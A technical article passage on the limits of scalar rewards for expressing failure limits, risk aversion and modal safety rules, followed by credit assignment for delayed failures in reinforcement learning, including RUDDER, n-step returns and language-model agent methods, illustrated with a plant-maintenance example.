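Policy A breaks the limit, and policy B meets it at a cost of 100. The plant can meet the limit at a lower expected cost by choosing between them at random before each run. If it picks A with probability $q$, the probability of failure is $0.03q$ and the expected cost is $100(1-q)$. The probability of failure stays within the 1% limit as long as $q$ is at most one third. Within that range, the expected cost is lowest when $q$ is one third, at about 66.7.

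Now suppose a designer replaces the limit with a penalty $F$ for each failure. The expected total cost becomes

$$100(1-q) + 0.03\,qF = 100 + q\,(0.03F - 100)$$

This is a straight line in $q$, so unless the line is flat, its lowest point is at one end. The program always picks A when the penalty is below 3,333⅓ and always picks B when it is above. At exactly 3,333⅓, every value of $q$ gives a total of 100, so the right mixture ties with A, B and every other mixture, and no penalty makes it the only best choice.

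Researchers call a problem of this kind a constrained Markov decision process. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by Csaba Szepesvári, explains why the difficulty is general. Under any ordinary reward, at least one deterministic policy has the highest return, so no reward can make a random mixture the only best policy. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every strategy does equally well on average, so a player who knows how the opponent plays has no reason to randomise. Similarly, a program given the right penalty of 3,333 still gains nothing by mixing A and B.

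The best policy for one machine can also depend on the other machines. Suppose the 1% limit applies to a whole fleet, and half the fleet is new and can't fail yet. The plant can then use policy A on two thirds of the old machines instead of one third. But in an ordinary reward problem, some policy is best from every starting state, so the share of new machines would make no difference.

The limit violates two of the axioms, independence and continuity. B is better than A, because A breaks the limit. Independence says that mixing each of them with the same third possibility, in the same proportions, can't reverse that preference. But it does reverse when each is mixed, at one quarter, with a three-quarters chance of B. Mixing B with B just gives B, at a cost of 100. Mixing A with B gives a combination that fails 0.75% of the time, which stays within the limit, and costs only 75, so it is better.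 Continuity says that, because the best mixture is better than B and B is better than A, some gamble between the best mixture and A should be exactly as good as B. But any chance of A, however small, pushes the best mixture over the limit and makes it worse than B. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example with four possible histories.

Recording more in the state doesn't let a single reward express a limit on how often a policy fails. The history of one run can show whether that run failed, but not whether the policy fails in 1% of runs or 3%.

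### What a large penalty can do

A plant manager might reply that this matters little, because with a penalty of 5,000 the program picks B and never has a failure. The plant pays 33.3 more than it needs to but stays within its limit.

This reply is stronger than the example suggests. Suppose engineers know one policy that never fails and costs 100, and no policy has a negative cost. Under a penalty $F$, the best policy's total can't exceed 100, so its failure probability $f$ satisfies

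$$fF \le 100, \qquad\text{or}\qquad f \le \frac{100}{F}$$

A penalty of 10,000 therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most 1%, even if nobody knows how often the other policies fail. This guarantee assumes that the program finds the best policy. If the policy it finds has a total up to 50 below the best, the bound rises to 1.5%. A smaller penalty may be enough, but only if the engineers' estimates are right. If they believe A fails 3% of the time, they may think a penalty of 4,000 is enough. But if A actually fails 2% of the time, its total is 80, and the program picks A, which breaks the limit.

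Szepesvári points out that randomising, as the mixture does, is hard to defend in many applications because it raises questions of accountability and explanation. A fitter hurt by a machine that the plant chose not to service might reasonably object that the machine's risk was 3%, whatever the fleet average. If the plant refuses to randomise, B is the right answer after all, and the plant can reach it by setting a large penalty.

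Without randomisation, though, a penalty can miss a better policy. Suppose the plant also has a policy D, which costs 80 and fails 0.9% of the time, making it the cheapest single policy within the limit. D beats A only if the penalty exceeds 3,810, and beats B only if the penalty is below 2,222. No penalty meets both conditions, so the plant pays 100 for B when 80 would have been enough. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) describe this as a general limitation of weighted sums, which can't pick out a solution in a concave part of the trade-off curve. The plant could search for policies like D directly, but Szepesvári reports that even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets a given set of limits is NP-hard.

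Another approach is to let the penalty change during training. The program raises $F$ while failures are above the limit and lowers it while they are below. In the original example, $F$ climbs past 3,333, the program switches to B, failures stop, $F$ falls again, and the program goes back to A. In a small simulation, Szepesvári found that the policy settled on the right mixture when the penalty adjusted faster than the policy, but kept swinging from one extreme to the other when the policy adjusted faster. He adds that nearly all the papers on constrained problems that used two speeds had the policy adjust faster. A plant that stopped training during such a swing could be left with a policy that fails 3% of the time.

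In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) study a wider class of goals, in which the objective is a convex function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. The class includes constrained problems. They show that a fixed reward for each state and action can't express these goals. They treat the problem as a game in which one player improves the policy and the other keeps changing the reward, so reward-based learning can solve some problems that no fixed reward expresses.

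### Absolute priority for safety

"No failure at any price" is stricter than a 1% limit, and it violates continuity. The owner prefers to pay for a service if skipping it carries any chance of failure and prefers to save the money otherwise, so no probability of failure makes the owner indifferent between the two.

Bowling and colleagues mention a 1953 result by Melvin Hausner that does not assume continuity. A list of numbers then replaces the single utility. The owner would compare failure probabilities first, and compare costs only when those probabilities were equal.

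A large finite penalty can often produce the same decision. Suppose the plant has a finite list of policies, and at least one of them never fails. Let $c_0$ be the cost of the cheapest failure-free policy, $c_{\min}$ the cost of the cheapest policy of any kind, and $f_{\min}$ the smallest failure probability above zero. If

$$F > \frac{c_0 - c_{\min}}{f_{\min}}$$

then every policy that can fail has a higher total than the cheapest failure-free one. The penalty doesn't affect the failure-free policies, so the program picks the cheapest of those, as the owner wanted. Random mixtures make no difference, because a mixture's total is an average of the totals of the policies in it.

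The penalty may have to be very large. If a policy that costs 50 and fails once in 10,000 runs is also available, the necessary penalty rises from 3,333 to 500,000.

If the plant can adjust its servicing by arbitrarily small amounts, there may be no penalty large enough to rule out failure. Suppose that cutting $s$ from a servicing budget of 100 gives a failure probability of $0.000003s^2$, which is 3% if the plant cuts everything. The cheapest choice under a penalty $F$ is then to cut about $166{,}667/F$ (or everything, if the penalty is very small). With a penalty of a million, the program cuts 0.17 and the plant fails less than once in ten million runs. Most owners would accept that risk, but it doesn't meet a requirement of "no failure at any price".

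If every policy has some chance of failure, they all break the rule, so it doesn't help the owner choose between them. The owner could instead ask for the lowest achievable probability of failure. For a finite list of policies, maximizing a reward with a large enough penalty for failure would also achieve this.

### The best policy and the whole ranking

A penalty can pick the right best policy and still rank other policies wrongly. Suppose $F$ = 10,000 and the owner puts safety absolutely first. The owner prefers a failure-free policy that costs 200 to a mixture that uses A once in a thousand runs and B otherwise, because the mixture sometimes fails. With the penalty, the failure-free policy totals 200 and the mixture totals 100.2, so the program ranks the mixture higher.

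Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue that a reward needs to rank all policies correctly. They concede that every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward. But learning in a complex environment usually produces an imperfect policy, so, as with Pitis's fixed discounts, getting the best policy right isn't enough.

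Skalse and Abate prove that, by this standard, one reward can replace several only if a weighted sum of them gives the same ranking. The proof relies on the same linearity as the linear programming method of Abel and colleagues. If a new reward's return depends on the policy only through the returns of the old rewards, it must be a linear function of those returns. Skalse and Abate compare the result to a 1955 theorem in economics by John Harsanyi, who showed that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

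A limit then has an equivalent reward only in the trivial cases where every policy meets the limit, no policy can do better than just reach it, or the limited quantity and the quantity to maximise rank all policies alike. Ranking rewards by absolute priority has an equivalent reward only if the lower-priority rewards add nothing, for example because they rank policies exactly as the first does or in reverse order. Judging each policy by its worst score on several measures has an equivalent reward only if the same measure is always the lowest.

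These results apply to all policies, including random ones, and they keep the states, actions and discount fixed. They don't show how much harm a wrong ranking does. In the example above, the misranked mixture fails three times in 100,000 runs, well within a 1% limit. Skalse and Abate leave open how much regret could result from using a single reward as an approximation.

### Aversion to rare disasters

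A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000,000 has an expected cost of 1,000. A program that minimises expected cost will therefore accept that risk rather than pay 2,000 for a precaution against it. But an owner could sensibly pay for the precaution if the loss would bankrupt them.

If the disaster is a single recognisable event, the designer can easily fix the problem without violating any axiom by raising the penalty for it from 1,000,000 to 3,000,000. The expected penalty then rises to 3,000, and the program takes the precaution.

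The harder case is a disaster that consists of several ordinary losses. Suppose each breakdown costs 400 and the plant has 1,000 in cash, so it survives two breakdowns but not three. Economists often describe aversion to such outcomes with a concave utility function, under which each extra unit of money is worth less than the one before. The designer would want to apply such a function to the total return, but Skalse and Abate prove that a reward can't generally express the resulting objective. If the discount is fixed at 0.5 or more and two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, the return under one is a positive multiple of the return under the other, plus a constant. This rules out the usual formulas for risk aversion, including exponential, logarithmic and quadratic utility.

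The fixed discount matters to this result. Suppose the owner's utility for a total undiscounted cost $C$ is $1 - e^{aC}$, where $a$ is a positive number. If a step costs $c$ and the history $h$ follows it, then

$$u(t \cdot h) = \bigl(1 - e^{ac}\bigr) + e^{ac}\,u(h)$$

This has the form that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh allow, with $e^{ac}$ as the multiplier. With $a$ = 0.001, a breakdown costing 400 makes everything after it count about 1.5 times as much. But Bowling and colleagues don't allow a multiplier above 1.

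For other curves, the program needs a record of how much it has already lost. If the state includes the plant's remaining cash, the designer can add a bankruptcy charge to any breakdown that takes the cash below zero. A program with 200 left will then pay for services that it would have skipped with 1,000. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), by Ávila Pires and colleagues, uses a running record of this kind, called stock. Its methods track the whole distribution of returns, not only the average. Earlier methods without stock could optimise only expected utilities. Researchers have used stock mainly for risk measures, which summarise how bad the bad outcomes are, for instance by averaging the worst 5%.

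Bowling and colleagues also recommend a richer state for risk-sensitive goals. In their example, the agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the objective penalizes variance heavily enough, the agent should always choose the reward that brings the total to 1. It can do this only if its state includes the first reward, and then an ordinary reward is enough for it to learn the right choice.

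A richer state gives the correct optimal policy, but it can't fix another problem with a variance penalty. Suppose an owner scores a gamble by its mean minus three times its variance. A certain gain of 1 scores 1, which beats a certain gain of 0. If each is mixed equally with a certain gain of 0, the first becomes a half chance of gaining 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. It scores −0.25 and loses to the second, which is still a certain 0. Mixing has reversed the owner's preference, which violates independence. The owner would also turn down a free chance of gaining something, which is a good reason not to use this objective.

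Many people would pay more to cut a risk of failure from 1% to zero than from 11% to 10%, but any fixed penalty for failure values the two reductions equally. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* cites the best-known example, the paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, as a conflict between the independence axiom and risk-sensitive objectives. Not all risk aversion conflicts with independence, since an owner who maximises a concave utility of the year's total satisfies it.

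### Keeping an option open

The rule "The crew must always be able to shut the plant down within a minute" concerns what could happen, even if nobody ever shuts the plant down. Skalse and Abate call such requirements modal. They define a modal reward as one that depends on the state, the action and the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. For example, the program might lose 1 point whenever it enters a state from which it can't reach a safe shutdown.

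In one known plant, an ordinary reward can express the same requirement. Engineers list the states from which a shutdown is possible, and the designer penalises all the others. But Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward matches a modal reward in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on the environment never affects how it ranks policies. Suppose two plants have the same sensors and controls, but the standby valve works in only one. Running with the main valve closed is acceptable in that plant and forbidden in the other, so the same penalty can't be right for both.

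Skalse and Abate object that writing the list takes detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is supposed not to need. The objection is weaker in a factory, where engineers have drawings and manuals. However, if skipped maintenance lets the standby valve seize, the list becomes wrong without anyone noticing. Engineers could add the result of a regular valve test to the state, or require a real shutdown every month. Either would turn the ability to shut down into an event that a reward can depend on, although the valve might still seize between tests.

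An ordinary reward already gives some value to keeping options open. If emergencies occur during training and reduce the reward enough, the program learns to keep the standby valve working. The modal rule is useful when emergencies in the training environment are too rare or too mild to teach this. Skalse and Abate make a similar point about simulators, arguing that a program that avoids states close to danger may cope better with errors in the simulation than one that avoids only the danger.

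### Values that cannot be ranked

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* questions the completeness axiom with an argument from the philosopher Ruth Chang. A stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. There may likewise be no common scale on which to compare happiness and justice.

Being unable to compare two outcomes is different from being indifferent between them. A manager who was indifferent between a week's lost production and a small risk of injury to a fitter would prefer the lost production if its cost fell slightly. If the manager still can't say which is better after that change, the two outcomes were not equally good, and no pair of numbers represents the manager's view correctly.

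A program trained on a single reward will still compare lost production with injury, because the penalties for each imply a rate of exchange, even if the designer chose them without thinking about it. *Three Dogmas* recommends only that designers know what the five axioms commit them to and be open to other ways of describing goals.

One alternative is to give the program several rewards and have it learn a range of policies for people to choose from. This helps when the people responsible for safety didn't write the code. People still have to weigh the rewards against each other, because the plant can run only one policy.

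### Is the reward hypothesis false?

*The Reward Hypothesis is False*, an earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, argues that multi-objective, risk-averse and modal tasks are natural goals, proves that no scalar Markov reward expresses them, and concludes that this disproves the hypothesis. Their 2024 paper has much the same mathematics but makes the weaker claim that there are limits on what Markov rewards can express.

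Bowling and colleagues don't dispute that these goals cause problems. They argue that a goal without a Markov reward must violate one of their assumptions or axioms, and that if it violates the fifth axiom, a richer state may solve the problem. They also say that constrained problems do not always fit their notion of goals and purposes.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as a goal. The answer from Bowling and colleagues is convincing for losses that add up to a disaster, because the missing information is a fact about the past that the plant can record. It is less convincing for limits on failure, which regulators and insurers impose whether or not the limits satisfy independence. But a strict limit is an odd thing to want for its own sake. An owner who took it literally would spend a million to reduce the probability of failure from 1.01% to 1% and nothing to reduce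 it further. It seems more likely that people use limits because they are easy to state and check, and that they actually care about something closer to a weighted sum.

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025, revised 2026) argue that living things have goals that violate the axioms. An animal must keep its temperature, acidity and other variables within certain limits to survive. Hamidi and Deacon accept that an animal can have many needs without violating the axioms, because a fixed formula can combine them into one number. They object that a need is a minimum to satisfy, not a quantity to maximise. Gathering food while keeping the risk of death below a set limit is a constrained problem, so it can violate the independence axiom, and the best policy may be to choose at random whether to forage, with a probability of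 one half.

The argument depends on the animal having a budget for its probability of death. If the animal only has to avoid overheating, a reward can penalise overheating as an event. Hamidi and Deacon show that a reward could not express a risk budget, but not that animals have one. They also argue that completeness fails because evolution produces organisms in different niches that nobody can rank against one another. That may be true of evolution as a whole, but a single organism could still have a complete ranking of its own possible futures.

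Vamplew and colleagues dispute what *Reward is enough* says about intelligence and about which goals a single number can express. In that paper, David Silver and his co-authors hold that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They also prefer a general method to special methods for problems with several objectives, because a solution to the general problem covers the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the scalar case is the special one, since a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry.

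Vamplew and colleagues are right that weighted sums never select some policies, such as D, and can't reproduce absolute priority exactly. Silver and his co-authors are right that a single reward can express many attitudes to risk if the state includes the running total. The argument about generality doesn't settle much, because an agent with a list of rewards still needs a rule for choosing between policies. If that rule is a weighted sum, the agent makes the same choices as it would with a single reward.

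Vamplew and colleagues also give a practical reason for keeping the rewards separate. An agent that has learned about each objective can adapt quickly when people change their priorities, whereas one trained only on the total may have to learn again. They imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system that tracks the objectives separately could detect that the right trade-off is unclear, then request human guidance or shut down safely.

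Separate records also make it easier to find out what went wrong. With a failure penalty of about 3,333, policies A and B both have an expected total cost of 100, so an inspector who sees only the totals can't tell which one fails in 3% of runs.

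## Why delayed consequences are hard to learn from

A plant's program can learn to omit treatments it should carry out, even when the reward is exactly right. If a failure comes hundreds of steps after its cause, discounting may shrink its weight to almost nothing. Even without discounting, the program has to link the failure to the omission, and it has to try both treating and not treating often enough to reveal a difference in failure rates.

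### Late consequences and late signals

Engineers often use "delay" for a different problem, in which measurements or commands arrive late. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) surveys such systems. With an observation delay of τ steps, the agent at time $t$ sees the state from time $t-\tau$. With an action delay, the machine at time $t$ carries out the agent's command from time $t-\tau$. A controller working from old vibration readings may correct a fault that has already passed, and even a small delay can destabilise an otherwise stable system.

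One direct remedy is to add recent observations and actions to the state, which restores the Markov property. With a delay of three steps and two possible actions, there are only eight sequences of recent actions to track. Alves Neto warns that longer delays make the state larger and learning slower.

In the treatment example, the sensor readings arrive and the crew acts immediately. Only the failure is delayed, and this remedy restores nothing more once the plant keeps a service log.

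### Discounting a distant failure

Treating the part is worthwhile when the discounted cost of the failure, $\gamma^{515}F$, exceeds the treatment's cost of 25. A common setting for γ is 0.99, and $0.99^{515}$ is about 0.0057, so the program treats the part only if the failure would cost more than about 4,400. It omits the treatment when the failure would cost 1,000, which is discounted to 5.7, but treats the part when the failure would cost 10,000, which is discounted to 57.

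With γ at 0.999, the failure costing 1,000 is discounted to about 597, and any failure cost above 42 justifies treatment. Longer delays raise this threshold sharply. If the damage took 1,030 steps to cause a failure instead of 515, a program with γ at 0.99 would omit the treatment unless the failure cost more than about 780,000.

The program has found the best policy for the discounted return, so the fault lies in the discount factor γ, which is as much a part of the goal as the reward is. If each step lasts ten seconds and γ is 0.99, a cost an hour away counts for less than 3% of the same cost now, which is a much steeper discount than any plant owner would apply. To match an interest rate of 5% a year, γ would have to be only about 0.000000015 below 1.

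Designers choose lower values mostly because they make learning easier. Many programs estimate the value of one state from their estimate for the next, and so inherit its errors. If every such update adds the same error $e$, the total error $x$ satisfies $x = e + \gamma x$, which gives

$$x = \frac{e}{1-\gamma}$$

That is $100e$ when γ is 0.99 and $1{,}000e$ when γ is 0.999. Raising γ gives distant failures more weight in the program's decisions, but it also makes the program's estimates of them less reliable.

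### When prevention can wait

All this assumes the crew must treat the part now or never. Suppose instead that the wear is visible and that a service at any time before the failure restores the part. A program that skips the service today can then reconsider at every later step. One step before the failure, the penalty of 1,000 is discounted only to 990 and the service costs 25, so the program orders the service.

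Discounted to the start, 514 steps earlier, the last-minute service costs 0.14 and the failure costs 5.7. The service is still the better choice because discounting shrinks both costs by nearly the same factor. But discounting also gives the program a reason to delay the service for as long as possible, which is harmless only if the program can tell when the part is about to fail.

The effect of discounting therefore depends on the time between the last chance to prevent a failure and the failure. If that time is $k$ steps, the program acts when $\gamma^k F$ exceeds 25. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and a failure cost $F$ of 1,000, it acts if $k$ is at most 367. It would stop corrosion that becomes irreversible 300 steps before the failure, but not 400 steps before.

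Lee and colleagues suggest discounting as a heuristic explanation for why one of their programs rarely serviced its bearings. But their planner prevented every failure while looking only 20 steps ahead, so servicing in their model could be put off until a failure was near.

### One-step updates and whole-episode returns

Setting γ to 1 removes the discounting problem and leaves credit assignment. The most widely used approach is temporal-difference learning. After each step, the program calculates the error

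$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

where $V$ is its current estimate of a state's value, and moves $V(S_t)$ by a fraction α of that error.

Suppose all the estimates start at zero and an untreated part fails. Only the estimate for the state just before the failure changes, because every earlier state led to one whose estimate was still zero. Each further failure spreads the change one state further back. The estimate for omitting the treatment doesn't change until more than 500 parts have failed, and then it changes very little. With α at 0.1 and a failure penalty of 1,000, it takes more than 4,700 failures for the estimated penalty for omission to pass 25. A program such as DQN stores its experience and learns from it repeatedly, so it doesn't need to destroy 4,700 parts, but it still has to work backwards through its records thousands of times.

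*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) states that the number of updates needed grows exponentially with the delay. In the treatment example, this happens if each estimate is a plain average of all its past targets, so that the hundredth update moves it only a hundredth of the way to the new target. The program would then need more than $10^{200}$ failures. If α is fixed instead, the number grows roughly in proportion to the delay.

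Whole-episode (Monte Carlo) learning avoids the slow spread. The program waits until the part's life is over, adds up all the rewards that followed the omission and moves its estimate towards that total. With α at 0.1, a single failure raises the estimated loss from omission from 0 to 100, which is enough to make treatment look better.

The drawback is noise. Suppose the plant's other costs vary independently from step to step with a standard deviation of 50. Over 515 steps their total has a standard deviation of about 1,135, which is more than the cost of the failure. A common rule of thumb for the number of cases needed under each choice is

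$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference in average cost and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If omission always leads to a failure costing 1,000, the difference is 975 and about 22 lives under each choice are enough. If omission leads to failure in one case in ten, the difference falls to 75 and the number rises to about 3,800.

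Arjona-Medina and colleagues add that noise in a late reward disturbs the estimates for every earlier state that can lead to it. The number of these states grows exponentially with the delay at first, then more slowly once most states are affected. One-step updates are less affected by this noise because each target includes the reward from only one step.

Programs can also combine the two methods. An $n$-step return adds up $n$ actual rewards and then relies on an estimate:

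$$G_t^{(n)} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1}R_{t+n} + \gamma^n V(S_{t+n})$$

With $n$ at 64, information about the failure reaches the omission in nine jumps. With the same α of 0.1 and no noise from other costs, the estimated cost of omission passes 25 after about 44 failures instead of more than 4,700. However, each update is noisier and depends more on whoever chose the actions during those 64 steps. If an old crew followed an omission with other mistakes, the 64-step return includes the costs of those mistakes in the estimated cost of the omission.

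### Moving the reward to its cause

RUDDER, a method from Arjona-Medina and colleagues, tries to remove the delay by changing when the reward arrives. It trains a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step, to predict an episode's total return at each step. It then uses the change in that prediction as the step's reward.

Suppose crews treated half the parts in the records, and an untreated part always fails at a cost of 1,000. Before the crew decides, the best prediction is −512.5, halfway between −25 for a treated part and −1,000 for an untreated one. If the crew omits the treatment, the prediction drops to −1,000, so the immediate reward is −487.5. If the crew treats the part, the prediction rises to −25 and the reward is +487.5. When an untreated part later fails, the prediction doesn't change, so the reward is zero.

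The changes in the network's predictions add up to its final prediction. RUDDER adds any difference between this prediction and the true return as an extra reward at the end. Every episode therefore keeps its original total reward, and the best policy stays the same even if the network predicts badly. If the network predicts perfectly, the expected future reward is zero at every step, and the program only has to average immediate rewards. The new reward isn't Markov, since it depends on the previous step as well as the latest one. It also depends on the policy that produced the data, so the network has to keep learning as the policy changes.

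If a service log shows the omission in every later state, the network could use the log to predict the failure at the end of the episode, and the reward would come as late as before. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away" and avoid it by giving the network the differences between consecutive steps, so that an omission shows up at the step when it enters the log.

They also measured how many episodes several methods needed to learn an artificial task with a late reward. These are the averages over 100 trials:

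| Delay in steps | One-step learning with traces | Whole-episode learning | RUDDER |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 66,141 | 10,921 | 3,520 |
| 20 | 171,572 | 22,911 | 3,814 |
| 30 | 305,894 | 41,922 | 3,667 |

Traces let a one-step method pass part of each error further back, with a weight that fades at every step. Here each step multiplied the weight by 0.9, which leaves about 12% after 20 steps and practically nothing after 515.

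RUDDER's learning time hardly changed with the delay. The other two methods don't show the exponential growth that Arjona-Medina and colleagues emphasise. One-step learning took 2.6 times as long when the delay went from 10 to 20, and 1.8 times as long when it went from 20 to 30. Exponential growth would have made these two factors equal.

The gains were smaller on tasks that weren't designed to have this problem. On 52 Atari video games, RUDDER learned faster than the standard method on 32 and slower on 20, and its final scores were higher on 29 and lower on 23. It did best on games with long delays. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the network has trouble with very long sequences and may produce spurious rewards. They cut the Atari games into chunks of 500 frames. A 500-step chunk would be slightly too short to contain both the omission and the failure in the treatment example.

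*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several later methods. One fits a reward to each state and action so that the rewards in an episode add up as closely as possible to its return. Another spreads the return evenly over the steps, so each of 515 steps before a failure with a reward of −1,000 would receive about −1.9. Harmless steps then receive the same penalty as the omission, but they also occur in episodes without failures, so averaging over many episodes gradually separates the two.

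### Experiments with long horizons

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019), from a group at DeepMind, presents a set of small diagnostic tests for learning programs. One of its credit assignment tests, the umbrella test, has the same structure as the treatment example. Only the agent's first decision matters, and a long chain of irrelevant variables separates that decision from the result. The agent gets 1,000 episodes at each of several lengths between 1 and 100 steps. The score runs from zero for random choice to one for perfect play.

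DQN did "quite well" on the credit assignment tests as a group, while a recurrent program that learned its policy directly usually did worse. The delay in the treatment example is 515 steps, more than five times the length of the longest umbrella test, so a good score on the umbrella tests is little evidence of how well a program would learn over that delay.

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data would solve the problem. They studied offline learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything new. Their four simulated robot tasks included rearranging eight cubes and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. They generated up to a billion steps of data for each environment, about a thousand times the usual amount, and removed other difficulties such as interpreting camera images.

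None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely with the eight cubes. Performance often levelled off far below 100% as the amount of data grew. Making one program's network up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but didn't solve them. The same methods succeeded with fewer objects and data collected in the same way, so the data probably didn't cause the failures.

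To find out why, Park and colleagues built a simple combination lock. The agent must choose the correct one of two actions in each of $H$ states, and a wrong choice sends it back to the beginning. They compared one-step DQN with 64-step DQN on locks with 256 to 4,096 states, without discounting and with data that covered all the states. One-step DQN's success fell faster as the lock grew longer. The two had similar temporal-difference errors, but one-step DQN's value estimates were much less accurate, especially in states further from the end.

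The temporal-difference error compares one estimate with the next, so it can be small even when every estimate in a chain is wrong. An engineer who watched only that error during training would then see no sign of a problem.

On the robot tasks, $n$-step returns often improved both the final performance and the benefit from extra data. Splitting the policy in two also helped, with one part choosing an intermediate goal and the other selecting actions to reach it. SHARSA, which combined both ideas, was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, though it didn't master them all.

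These tasks are harder than the treatment example in one respect, because success requires a long chain of correct decisions. The treatment example has one important decision followed by a long wait. Splitting up the policy wouldn't help in the treatment example, but $n$-step returns would.

### Language-model agents

Much of the newest work on credit assignment concerns language models that carry out long tasks with tools such as web browsers. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes the usual problem, in which an agent receives a question, takes a series of actions, observes the result of each and then gives an answer. The whole sequence earns a single reward of 1 or 0.

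A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same question several times and compares the results. If two of eight attempts succeed, every action in the successful attempts receives a score of about +1.7 and every action in the others about −0.6. A useful search in a failed attempt gets the same −0.6 as the mistake that caused the failure. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

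TRACE scores the individual actions. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, take a frozen copy of the original model and measure how probable it finds the correct answer after each tool call. If $d_k$ is the remaining gap after $k$ calls, based on the average log-probability of the answer's words, the next call earns

$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A call that halves the gap scores about 0.69, however large the gap was, and a call that widens it scores below zero. The total depends only on the first and last gaps, so the model can't raise it by making pointless calls. Because a search may only lead to a page that the model opens later, TRACE also gives each call some credit for progress over the next few calls.

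On a test of difficult web research, a small model answered 7.2% of questions correctly before training, 30.0% after GRPO and 35.6% after TRACE. For a larger model the figures were 8.4%, 36.4% and 42.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from GRPO's ordinary training on final results, and TRACE's finer credit added about six points. In one set of runs with the small model, the longest look-ahead gave 28.9%, below the 30.0% reached without the finer credit. Tao and colleagues caution that they trained each of these variants only once.

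TRACE depends on visible progress, such as a search that finds text making the answer easier to predict. In the plant, an omitted treatment changes no sensor reading until the part fails. A similar method would therefore assign no blame to the omission unless the model used to measure progress already predicted failures from omissions.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a score for the whole attempt with a score for each step, weighting them by the probability the model assigned to its own response. With two sizes of model, this method had the highest average success rates among those compared on simulated household tasks and online shopping.

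Researchers have so far tested credit assignment methods on fairly short sequences. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) reports that tests have used 5 to 30 turns, while agents that repair software routinely take 50 to 100 or more. TRACE, which appeared after the survey, allowed up to 60 tool calls.

### Trying the alternative

An agent can't assign credit for a result it has never seen. The best-known test of this problem is the deep sea, which Osband and colleagues describe. The agent starts at the top left of an $N$ by $N$ grid and drops one row at each step, moving left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, but moving right every time earns a large reward at the end. An agent that moves at random finds the reward with probability $2^{-N}$, which is about one in a thousand for a grid of 10 and one in $10^{15}$ for a grid of 50.

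Only one of the three programs compared could solve large grids, a version of DQN that trains several value networks and uses the disagreement between them to decide what to explore. It failed on large grids with fewer than ten networks but solved them reliably with more. A factory would face a similar problem if a coating protected a part only after 20 consecutive applications, because random trials would complete the series about once in a million attempts.

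Failures can also be hard to find. If wear is visible and every service restores the part, a program that services at random half the time would have to skip 515 services in a row before a part failed, which has a probability of about $10^{-155}$. At first, the program would learn only that servicing costs money. It would service less and less often, and would learn that servicing prevents failures only when parts began to fail.

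When the damage is irreversible, skipping one treatment is enough to cause a failure, so random trials find failures easily. But each trial destroys a part and takes 515 steps. More systematic exploration has the same problem, because a program designed to try actions with uncertain outcomes will skip treatments too. Training in a simulator is harmless, but the simulator must already include the damage that the program is supposed to discover.

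Overestimating the cost of skipping treatment is also harder to detect than underestimating it, because a program that makes this mistake will keep treating the part and may never produce evidence that the treatment wastes money. An underestimate will become apparent, but only when parts fail.

### Hidden and rare damage

If nobody keeps a service log, the program has to remember the omission itself. Osband and colleagues tested memory by showing an agent one of two signals at the start of an episode and asking it to report the signal at the end. DQN, which had no memory, failed at every length above one step. A recurrent program did well up to 30 steps but no better than chance beyond that. Its training used 30-step stretches of experience, so it never learned to connect events further apart. Recording the omission in a log is much simpler than building a network that can remember it for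 515 steps.

Rare failures cause trouble even with a perfect log and no noise from other costs. Suppose 1.5% of untreated parts fail and 1% of treated ones do. If a failure costs 10,000, the treatment saves 50 on average and costs 25, so it is worth doing. To detect the difference, the rule of thumb gives

$$n \approx \frac{16 \times 0.0125 \times 0.9875}{0.005^2} \approx 7{,}900$$

machine lives with treatment and the same number without. A company with 200 machines, each with a part that lasts a year, would need 79 years to collect them. In a smaller sample, the failures may not appear at all. If the failure rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 lives will pass without a single failure.

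Simulating 15,800 lives of 515 steps each would take about eight million steps, less than a hundredth of the number in the largest datasets that Park and colleagues used, so computing power is not the obstacle. But the program would learn the failure rates that the engineers had put into the simulator, and the engineers would still need to observe 15,800 real lives to know whether those rates were right.

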